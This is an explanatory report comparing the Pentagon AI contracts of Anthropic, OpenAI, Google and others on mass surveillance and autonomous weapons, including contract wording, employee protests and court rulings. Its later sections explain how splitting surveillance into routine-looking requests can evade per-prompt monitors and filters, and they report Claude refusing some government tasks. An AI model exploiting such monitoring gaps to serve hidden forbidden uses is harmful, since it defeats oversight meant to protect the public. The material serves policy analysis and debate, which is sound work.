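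Unlike the red line, the February contract clause forbids the swarm only if law or policy requires human control, and the directive allows officials to approve such a weapon. The principles are therefore consistent with the published clause but not with the red line as most readers would understand it.

OpenAI could argue that its Pentagon contract is stricter than its general principles, which don't oblige it to power every weapon they permit. If the contract really contained an absolute ban, the two documents could both stand. But the only weapons clause that OpenAI has published is qualified, and the principles describe "an evolution in our approach". Alternatively, OpenAI may always have used "autonomous weapons" to mean only weapons without appropriate human judgment. That would remove the inconsistency, but it would also mean that the February red line ruled out much less than it appeared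 to.

The difference matters most for future contracts, because OpenAI could agree to let the Pentagon run the swarm in this example without violating its current principles, while Anthropic would have to abandon its stated red line to do the same.

The principles will also develop through individual decisions, which OpenAI compares to case law. It plans to share these precedents with "the company", subject to legal and security limits, but has not promised to publish them, so outsiders may never learn what it has counted as appropriate human judgment. OpenAI seems likely to accept the government's judgment in close cases. Altman told employees in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions," and OpenAI has since written that decisions about force and privacy belong to governments that are accountable to their public and respect the rule of law.

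### What the released contract documents show

OpenAI did not publish the full contract. Mulligan told one critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of documents about the Pentagon's AI contracts through a freedom of information lawsuit and published reports on them in September 2026. The documents include a version of OpenAI's contract for classified networks dated 27 February.

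That version confirms that OpenAI agreed to embed engineers with the military. Biddle reports that they can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run operations. OpenAI had presented its staff's involvement as a safeguard, but Biddle describes their job as helping government employees install and use the system. The engineers might also check for misuse. The contract's "System Oversight" section may cover this, but the government redacted all of it.

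Another document, an updated contract labeled P00003, appeared to contradict OpenAI's statement in February that it would not give the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or remove key safeguards to improve their performance. The contract called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicated that OpenAI had agreed to P00003, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

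OpenAI said the document was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract did not contain it. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that this one was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson then said the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

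The denials are plausible, because an agency can easily release the wrong file and both parties now give the same account. The government could settle the matter by releasing the correct version, but its lawyer had no "definitive timeline" for doing so. The February contract contains the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but all the text beneath it is redacted.

Even if the phrase was only a proposal, it shows what the Pentagon wanted. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model". A milder explanation is that military planners would need a model that refuses less often than the consumer version of ChatGPT, which won't help prioritize targets for drone strikes even though the July principles can allow that work. Such a model could still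 decline to profile Americans. The released text does not show which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove.

The classified deployment expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal, which GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* describes as an "other transaction agreement". Tillipman explains that such agreements fall outside the main federal contracting rules and have no standard process for disputes. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon violated it, but that right depends on terms OpenAI has not published.

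Neither of The Intercept's September reports mentions a signed copy of the March amendment, and one calls the 27 February version the "latest iteration" of the agreement. The signed text may exist but be missing from the release. OpenAI says it added the new language to the contract, but no public document confirms that the ban on using purchased data took effect.

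## What have Google and the Pentagon's other suppliers promised, and how do the terms compare?

Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, two months after OpenAI did, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google has not published the text, and most of what outsiders know about its wording comes from The Information, the technology news site that broke the story. If that reporting is right, Google's limits are weaker than OpenAI's, and the Pentagon can ignore them without breaking the contract. Outsiders know even less about most other suppliers' terms.

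### What Google signed

The agreement amends an existing contract to let the military use Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Its sentence on limits, quoted in The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, covers domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, "including target selection". It says the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" either one "without appropriate human oversight and control".

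Two other terms further reduce Google's influence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, Google has no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The sentence about weapons is broader than Anthropic's ban in one way, because it mentions target selection. It clearly covers a model in a data center that picks targets for ordinary missiles, while Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous weapon" might not.

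The condition about human oversight makes little sense for surveillance. A person overseeing a weapon can catch the machine's mistakes, but officials who profile a whole population usually want the profiles, so their oversight doesn't protect the people being profiled. Taken literally, the sentence discourages only mass surveillance that lacks proper oversight. This doesn't seem to be a drafting error, because Google's public statement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, attaches the same condition to both weapons and surveillance.

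### Why "should not" is weaker than "shall not"

If a lease says a tenant "shall not" keep a dog, the landlord has grounds to act when the tenant gets one. If the wording is "should not", the landlord can complain but will struggle to show that the tenant broke a promise.

Google's contract says the Pentagon "should not" use Gemini for mass surveillance. That wording only records the two sides' shared view of how the military ought to behave. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who say the sentence creates no enforceable obligation for the Pentagon. If the contract said "shall not", Google could treat such use as a breach and claim whatever remedies the contract and the law provide.

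Google could argue that a court might treat the sentence as more than advice because it begins with "the parties agree". That argument would be hard to win, because the deal lets the Pentagon use the system for any lawful purpose and Google has disclaimed any veto over lawful operations. Even if the sentence had said "shall not", the parties could still have disagreed about what "appropriate" oversight means.

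The clause about vetoes would matter less if the limits were binding. As Anthropic's Amodei argued about his own bans, a supplier that rules out a use in advance isn't vetoing anyone's operational decisions. But Google has neither a binding ban nor a right to object later, unless the use is unlawful.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had thought OpenAI's March wording much better than February's, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to have secured a contractual guarantee against some kinds of mass domestic surveillance. "Even that contractual guarantee is not present in Google's deal," he said. He added that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its guarantee.

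Bullock also thinks Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. That reading may go too far, since a duty to help adjust filters doesn't necessarily oblige Google to accept every change. Some changes would be harmless, such as removing refusals that block legitimate work. But a developer with weak contract terms can normally still rely on its filters, and Google has agreed to help change its filters. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards.

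### What Google first proposed

During the negotiations, The Information reported that Google had proposed extra contract language to prevent Gemini from being used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons and their targeting, without "appropriate" human oversight and control. The final text covers the same two uses with the same condition. It is unclear from the reports whether Google's draft was binding, so the Pentagon may have softened a firm prohibition, or Google may never have asked for one.

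Google's proposal already contained the vague word "appropriate", which the Pentagon also uses in Directive 3000.09. A commander can meet the directive's standard without approving each strike, so Google was asking for little more on weapons than the military's own policy already required.

### The drone contest that Google left

Google had been stricter about a more specific project. It submitted one of the successful proposals in a Pentagon contest for technology to steer drone swarms by voice. On 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government it was dropping out. It cited a lack of "resourcing", but according to internal records seen by Bloomberg, the decision followed an ethics review.

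The news came out at the same time as the classified deal. The Next Web interprets the two decisions as drawing a line between selling general access to a model and building a specific weapon. The two differ morally, because engineers who tune a model to steer drones are more directly involved in what the drones do. But the line restricts only Google's own staff. The reported terms don't stop the military from using Gemini on a classified network for the job Google turned down, if the model is good enough at turning speech into commands.

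### The fight inside Google

*Why I left Google DeepMind*, a July 2026 essay by Alex Turner, describes his attempt to stop the deal. Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini. The essay gives only his side, and readers can't check his summaries of private conversations, but press reports confirm several of the main events.

Turner guessed that Google would ignore a mass protest but might listen to a few people it could not replace. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. In 2018, Dean had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the making, trading or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, also signed the pledge, which is much stronger than anything in Google's contract.

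In late February, about 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed "basic red lines". Dean then joined other researchers in signing a court brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that this made some Pentagon officials more wary of Google. They remembered that the company had dropped its work on Project Maven in 2018 after staff protests, and worried that it might accept broad terms now and back out later.

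Turner also wrote a 25-page counterproposal with two binding limits. The first would have barred Google's AI from being part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless humans had appropriate control over each engagement. The second would have barred the government from using the AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already identified subjects of an investigation. Unlike Anthropic's ban, the second limit would have protected people of every nationality. Missile defense and logistics would have stayed unrestricted.

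Under the proposal, if the government insisted on "all lawful use", Google would also ask to see the secret legal memoranda behind the government's intended uses, and could then decline some of those uses. An internal panel of seven senior staff would advise on contracts. Management could overrule the panel, but would disclose that it had done so to the company's AI employees in a yearly report.

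In March, senior managers repeatedly assured Turner that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. On 1 April he sent the document to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they never gave him an assessment.

Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, and he is surely right, since it had just rejected narrower ones from Anthropic. He wanted Google to walk away at that point, arguing that a second refusal, from a company of its size, would have made it easier for the rest of the industry to resist. That is plausible, but xAI had already agreed to supply its models, so the Pentagon would still have had a replacement for Claude.

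On the day Google signed, more than 600 other employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter urging him to refuse all classified work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Google went ahead with the agreement, although it had let its Project Maven contract lapse after about 4,000 employees signed the petition against that project.

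Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. and says Google never announced it internally. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues still didn't know about it a week later. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, but the researcher said the memo didn't explicitly mention the agreement.

Turner resigned, and in June René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, did too. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) takes its headline from Mayrhofer's verdict. In October, research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over DeepMind's military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had resigned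 or were about to.

In August, Dean left to found a start-up and Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive. No public evidence connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) noted that Hassabis's move followed "a groundswell of pushback" from employees and the exits of several leading researchers. There is no public sign that any of this changed the contract.

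### Have Google's principles changed?

Asked in an interview before the deal whether he had compromised on military work, Hassabis said, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits "substantially outweigh the risk of harm", and that Google still had to respect international law and human rights. He also argued that the world had become more dangerous and that technology companies needed to work with governments.

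Turner replies that weighing benefits against harms is not a principle, because a principle would rule something out in advance, even if the benefits later seemed to outweigh the harms. Hassabis co-wrote the February 2025 post in which Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Google changed its policy when it deleted its list of things it would not do whatever the benefits, though its test of benefits against harms may well have stayed the same.

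The test also works badly for a contract like this one, because Google can't weigh the benefits and harms of a use it doesn't know about. In the drone contest, Google's reviewers knew what the military wanted to build and could decide whether to help. With Gemini, Google approved every lawful use on classified networks in a single decision, and it may never hear about most of those uses.

Google also said in its defense that providing "API access to our commercial models" on "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible way to support national security. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Google has a point, since it isn't building a special model for the military. But "API access" suggests that requests go to Google's own servers, where the company can check them. Turner assumes that a classified network would instead run Gemini on machines with no connection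 back to Google. And the "industry standard" for classified work was about two months old, dating from xAI's and OpenAI's deals in February.

### xAI and the agreements of May 2026

xAI agreed to put its Grok models on classified systems in February, before either OpenAI or Google signed. Nolan describes its terms as allowing "all lawful use". The company has since become part of Elon Musk's rocket maker SpaceX, so later Pentagon documents list SpaceX as the supplier. No limit on surveillance or autonomous weapons in the agreement is public. xAI did not answer questions from Biddle about its contracts.

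On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". These include networks for secret information and for the most highly classified systems. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, mentions no limits other than lawfulness.

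Some of the deals may not have been final. A Pentagon spokesperson said that some companies were already under contract while others were still settling details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Oracle joined the list hours after the first announcement. Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said the same day that it would be "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", an obvious reference to Anthropic.

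**Nvidia**, which makes AI models as well as chips, gave up the most, as far as outsiders can tell. A person familiar with its agreement said Nvidia would not impose any usage policy or model license that restricts the Pentagon beyond what US law and the Constitution require. That commitment explicitly covers the development of autonomous weapons. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the Pentagon's use must respect Americans' civil liberties and constitutional rights, but there is no clear mechanism for monitoring this. Nvidia publishes the weights of its models, so the military can run them without its help, and the license was the main place where Nvidia could have written a ban.

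**Reflection AI**, a start-up backed by Nvidia, also focuses on open models. It had not publicly released one when the Pentagon chose it, so outsiders had no model license to read for clues.

**Amazon** said only that it had supported the military for more than a decade and looked forward to continuing. **Microsoft** declined to comment. Both companies have public rules that limit harmful uses of their AI, but neither has said whether the Pentagon must follow them. That seems unlikely, because Hegseth's January memorandum called for models without such constraints. Microsoft made its deal even though it had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

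It isn't clear how much the new agreements changed for Amazon and Microsoft. Both had long worked on classified systems, according to Finley and O'Brien (2026) in *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*. They also run cloud services that host other companies' models, so a limit on one of those models might come from its developer rather than from Amazon or Microsoft.

At least one supplier got extra wording. A person familiar with one agreement told Finley and O'Brien that it called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for respect for constitutional rights and civil liberties. Overseeing a mission is a looser requirement than approving each attack. Finley and O'Brien did not name the company, but the part about rights closely resembles the description of Nvidia's terms, so the agreement could be Nvidia's.

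### What the companies have not disclosed

In March, six Democratic senators asked xAI, OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft how the Pentagon could use their technology and what controls they had against misuse, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the seven suppliers in the May announcement other than OpenAI. She noted that neither they nor the Pentagon had released the contracts, and asked for copies by 20 July.

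Her questions show how little is public about these deals. She asked each company whether:

- the agreement covers intelligence agencies such as the NSA
- it allows mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons
- it prohibits use in support of immigration enforcement
- company staff with security clearances can see the military's prompts and the model's answers
- the company can stop a use that its safety team thinks crosses a red line

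OpenAI has at least made public claims about most of these points, though critics doubt some of them. In a separate letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them wording that it had not offered Anthropic. If it had, that would strengthen the case that the Pentagon objected more to Anthropic itself, or to its insistence on writing the rules, than to having limits.

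Warren worries that the contracts give the administration "free rein". Outsiders can't confirm that without reading them, and a contract that allows any lawful use still leaves the Pentagon's own weapons rules in place. But a company that had won strong limits would have good reason to announce them while its staff and several senators were demanding answers. OpenAI published its limits within a day of its deal.

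Biddle found no counterpart to OpenAI's redacted "System Oversight" section in the xAI and Google documents that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit. But as of September, the government had not handed over those two companies' agreements for classified networks, where an oversight section would matter most.

### Three cases

Enough is known about Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's terms to test them on specific uses. Anthropic's terms here are the two bans it refused to drop, which the Pentagon never accepted in a new contract. The comparison assumes that the government's lawyers consider each use lawful.

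In the first case, a military unit buys location records and has a model profile a million Americans. Anthropic forbids this as mass surveillance, though the Pentagon would probably object that buying data isn't surveillance. OpenAI's March amendment explicitly covers purchased data. In May, OpenAI told Finley and O'Brien that its agreement was the same one it had announced in early March. That suggests the amendment is part of the deal, but no signed copy is public. If it never took effect, the Pentagon could argue that the February text allows the profiles, because records anyone can buy are not "private". Google's contract says only that the military should not do this without appropriate oversight.

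In the second case, an officer marks an area on a map and sends in a drone swarm for two hours. A model chooses the targets and orders the attacks, and nobody approves or supervises them. This is what Anthropic means by a fully autonomous weapon, even though the officer set the area and the time, because Amodei's definition depends on who selects and engages the targets.

OpenAI's statements rule out the drone swarm, but its published contract clause may not. Its spokesperson told Biddle in September that the signed agreement permits no use "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The published clause forbids the swarm only if law or policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 allows senior officials to approve such a weapon. There is also a practical obstacle for now, because OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and the drones would have to stay connected. Drones using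 Google's models would probably need a connection too, since a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone.

Google's terms wouldn't stop the swarm even if their "should not" were binding, because the Pentagon could say that the officer's limits on time and area were appropriate human oversight.

In the third case, a model ranks possible targets and an officer approves each strike. All three companies allow this, and the military has used Claude for similar work inside Maven. OpenAI's July principles call for "heightened scrutiny" of such systems but don't rule them out. None of the three companies specifies how long the officer must spend on each decision. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule", warning that without a few seconds to think, a human operator can become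 "a rubber-stamping function", as Axios reported.

| Use | Anthropic's two bans | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling a million Americans from purchased data | **Forbidden:** "mass surveillance of Americans" | **Forbidden** if the March amendment is in force: "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information"; otherwise **unclear** | **Allowed:** "should not be used for" is not binding |
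| A drone swarm choosing targets for two hours inside an area set by an officer | **Forbidden:** "fully autonomous weapons" | **Allowed** if officials approve the weapon: banned only where policy "requires human control" | **Allowed:** "should not be used for" is not binding, and the officer's limits may count as "appropriate human oversight" |
| A model ranking targets that an officer approves one by one | **Allowed:** the ban covers only "fully" autonomous weapons | **Allowed:** the model does not "independently direct" a weapon | **Allowed:** the officer's approval provides "human oversight and control" |

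## Can a developer detect or stop a forbidden use?

Anthropic's terms forbid two of the three uses compared above, but the company probably would not have found out if the Pentagon had done either on a classified network. OpenAI says it can see more on its own deployment, which may be true, but it has published few details. Neither company has shown that it could reliably recognize mass surveillance from the requests a model receives.

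### Contract terms without a view of the network

Anthropic's two bans were a "purely contractual" limit, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put it in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the August order discussed earlier. Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems ended when it handed over the model, which the department or a main contractor then ran.

The government had claimed otherwise. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from that claim in the California case and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The concession makes the court's finding more credible because the government had a strong reason to contest it.

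A developer that can't read the logs has to rely on people telling it what is going on. But Michael's memorandum apparently listed the Anthropic employee's question to Palantir about the Maduro operation among the reasons Anthropic had become a greater risk. If the Pentagon treats questions as a sign of hostility, suppliers will presumably ask fewer.

### What training can block

A month later, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, seemed to say the opposite. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) states that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks it objects to, and that these restrictions had stopped government requests on "more than one occasion".

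The two accounts mostly describe different stages. Anthropic can shape a model before delivery but can't change it afterward. The D.C. Circuit's examples all come from before delivery. Anthropic has disabled Claude's ability to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a constitution, a written set of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. The district court also recognized training as a layer of protection.

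Neither example is one of Anthropic's two bans, but the constitution could overlap with them. A model trained to respect political freedom might refuse to list people likely to join a protest, even if nobody had trained it on the Pentagon's usage policy. "Purely contractual" accurately describes Anthropic's power to enforce that policy, but it may understate how often Claude's training would lead it to refuse a forbidden use.

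The best-documented refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 and involved the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. Some of the refused prompts may have been about pathogens, which a health agency has good reason to study. The district court saw no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

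The incident confirms that built-in safeguards can block a government user, but it is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave on a classified network. The Pentagon argued that Claude had also refused some of the Pentagon's own tasks, according to Courthouse News' *DC Circuit slams Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic as overreach*. Refusals by Claude Gov would be much stronger evidence for the appeals court's account. However, the district court treated as undisputed that Anthropic had heard only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance, apart from the negotiations over usage limits.

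At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas asked why Anthropic couldn't build its ban on lethal autonomous warfare into the model. Kelly Dunbar, the company's lawyer, replied that this was not currently possible because the model would need to detect whether a human was involved in the decision. Suppose Claude receives a drone image and a request to choose which of four vehicles to attack first. The answer may go to an officer's screen or straight to the drone, and the request can look identical in both cases. The military could add a note that an officer will review the choice, but the model can't verify that. Anthropic could train Claude to refuse all such requests, but that would also block targeting work that a human approves, which the company allows.

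Sharon Swingle, who argued the government's case, told the judges that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic not to build in hidden limits that would show up only in use, Courthouse News reported. The worry is reasonable up to a point. Pentagon testers give each new model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with those of other models and of people. This should reveal a common refusal, but it could miss a rare one in any supplier's model, not just Anthropic's. Dunbar pointed out that if the Pentagon doesn't trust its tests, it can decline to buy the next version.

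Enforcing a ban through the model may now carry a legal risk too. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent from the appeals ruling. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor is a supply-chain risk if it is "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case, and Henderson was describing an opinion she opposed, but her description fits the majority's emphasis on refusals. If she is right, the technical controls that make a ban credible also make it easier for the Pentagon to exclude the developer.

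### What a single prompt reveals

Mass surveillance can be harder for a model to recognize than autonomous warfare, because it depends on how many people the government is watching, and one prompt may concern only one of them. In the earlier example, an agency bought location records for a million American phones. A program could send the model one phone's records at a time and ask where the owner probably lives and works. An investigator with a warrant for a single suspect might send the same request. The prompt might not show how many other requests the program has sent, where the data came from, or whether the phone's owner is American.

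The agency could also split the work into separate requests. One might convert coordinates into street addresses, and another might sort addresses into clinics, mosques and offices. Each would look like routine data processing. The agency might do this without trying to hide anything, since programmers normally break large jobs into small steps.

A model is more likely to detect a forbidden use if it works as an agent and manages the whole job. For example, an instruction to profile everyone in a database of Americans reveals the scale immediately, and a developer could train the model to refuse it.

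When no single request reveals a forbidden use, someone has to look for patterns across many requests. A million nearly identical questions about American addresses in one week would stand out. Claude Gov's monitor scores individual prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores, so it can't search them for such a pattern. Even with access, Anthropic would have to distinguish domestic surveillance from bulk analysis of foreigners' phones, which its terms allow.

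### OpenAI's filters and cleared staff

OpenAI's classified deployment could give the company that wider view. OpenAI says it runs the filters itself, which would let it respond to a new kind of misuse by changing a filter, without training a new model. OpenAI criticized other labs for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, and the district court's findings suggest that this was a fair criticism of Anthropic.

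How much OpenAI can see depends on arrangements it hasn't described. Its staff would need records of past requests to find patterns, and the Pentagon may limit who can read them. OpenAI also doesn't explain in its public account whether the filters block forbidden requests or only flag them, or what happens if the Pentagon objects to a block.

Even a good filter would produce many false alarms, because forbidden requests are presumably rare. Suppose 10 out of a million requests are forbidden, and a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would catch nine forbidden requests and flag about 10,000 legitimate ones. Blocking every flagged request would disrupt a lot of legitimate military work, while reviewing them instead would require people with security clearances to read thousands of requests to find the nine.

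OpenAI says that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", but the only specific task it gives them is to "help improve systems over time". It doesn't say that they will approve requests. Even cleared staff normally get access only to the programs they need for their work, so an engineer who helps with logistics software might never hear about a surveillance project on the same network. An engineer who did find out could not discuss it with colleagues who lack clearance, possibly including the executives who would decide whether to end the contract.

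### Does an autonomous weapon need a model on board?

OpenAI also argues that models provided under its cloud contract can't power fully autonomous weapons, because these "would require edge deployment" on a device in the field. An example from the D.C. Circuit casts doubt on this. In it, Claude identifies an object as a military target, determines that it meets the criteria for an attack, and launches a strike, all of which a model in a data center could do.

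For example, a surveillance drone could send video to a data center, where image-recognition software marks the vehicles it sees. A language model could compare the vehicles with a commander's criteria, choose one and send its coordinates to a missile launcher. The missile would only need to reach those coordinates. Maven already connects many of these steps, with a person approving the strike. If the military removed the human approval, it would have an autonomous weapon system that used a language model in the cloud.

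A model that runs only in the cloud depends on a connection, which an enemy can jam. A delay of a few seconds may also be too long for stopping an incoming missile or hitting a fast-moving vehicle, though it hardly matters if the target is a building or a parked truck. Cloud-only deployment therefore rules out using OpenAI's models in drones that keep seeking targets after they lose contact, but it leaves other autonomous attacks possible.

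Its greater benefit may be that OpenAI could cut off access if it discovered a forbidden use. To discover one, OpenAI would have to know where the model's answers go, because a set of coordinates looks the same whether an officer reviews it or a launcher receives it directly. OpenAI would learn more from inspecting the software that connects the model to the launcher than from reading prompts, but the Pentagon would have to allow the inspection.

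### How Microsoft learned what a military customer was doing

In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew some services from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, because of mass surveillance. Microsoft's own checks had not uncovered the surveillance.

After employees and the public raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) reported in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people or had broken its terms. The company had brought in an outside firm, and the reviews included interviews with dozens of employees. Microsoft said it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the Israeli defense ministry did on government clouds run by other providers.

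On 6 August, The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

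Microsoft examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but not the unit's files, because its privacy commitments rule that out in such investigations. It found evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access".

An AI developer that can't see prompts might also notice from billing records that an agency's use of a model had suddenly increased, which could be a reason to ask questions. But the records alone would not show whether the agency was profiling Americans or translating foreign documents, and Microsoft knew what to look for only after journalists had described it.

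Withdrawing the services also may not have stopped the surveillance. A later Guardian article, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian's request for comment.

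Lawfare cites the case as evidence that private companies can use "kill switches" to limit government surveillance. Microsoft had such a switch because it ran the cloud service, so its position was closer to OpenAI's than to Anthropic's. A developer whose model runs on a classified American network would also be less likely to get help from the press, since people who leak classified information risk prosecution.

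### Ending the contract

If a developer learns of a breach, its main remedy is to end the contract. If OpenAI controls its cloud service as it says it does, it could also stop the forbidden use by cutting off access. Anthropic could not have cut off a copy of Claude already on a Pentagon system, which would have kept working until the Pentagon or its contractors removed it.

Anthropic might also have had trouble suing the Pentagon over a breach. The military used Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and those companies had agreed to the usage policy, so Anthropic's claim might have been against one of them instead. Much of the evidence would probably have been classified.

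A developer may not be able to withdraw its model quickly, either. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, he gave the Pentagon six months to do so and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was not helpful during the phase-out. Amodei had already offered to help with a transition, so the threat was never tested. A company that abruptly withdrew its model during a war could expect a harsher response.

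A developer could take the less drastic step of withholding its next model. A deployed Claude model never changes, so the Pentagon needs a new one to get any improvement. Models improve so quickly that an old one soon loses much of its appeal. But the Pentagon could continue the forbidden use with the model it already had, or switch to a supplier with looser terms.

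## Did Anthropic's refusal hold under government pressure?

Anthropic never accepted the Pentagon's terms, and there is no sign that it has since dropped either ban. In response, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, labeled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and moved classified military work to its competitors. One court found that this was illegal retaliation, while another upheld the Pentagon's right to exclude Claude from its own systems. However, Anthropic has no say over how the military uses the models that are replacing Claude.

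### From the January memorandum to the deadline

The military had used Claude for two years with both bans in place, and the Pentagon had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government's file contains no supply-chain concerns about Anthropic from before March 2026.

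Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 required an any-lawful-use clause in every AI contract. The Pentagon had been asking Anthropic for such a clause since the previous autumn. The memorandum turned that demand into a department-wide rule, which presumably made it harder for Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, to grant an exception.

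The dispute also became public. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei set out his views on surveillance and autonomous weapons in his January essay and in an interview with The New York Times on 12 February.

On 24 February, Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe or open to tampering. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

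If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might try to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California lawsuit, thought these threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger. They don't strictly contradict each other, since a military can depend on a product whose maker it distrusts, but a government that really feared sabotage would be unlikely to force that company to keep supplying it.

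Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The orders of 27 February and the two designations

Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except that the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY".

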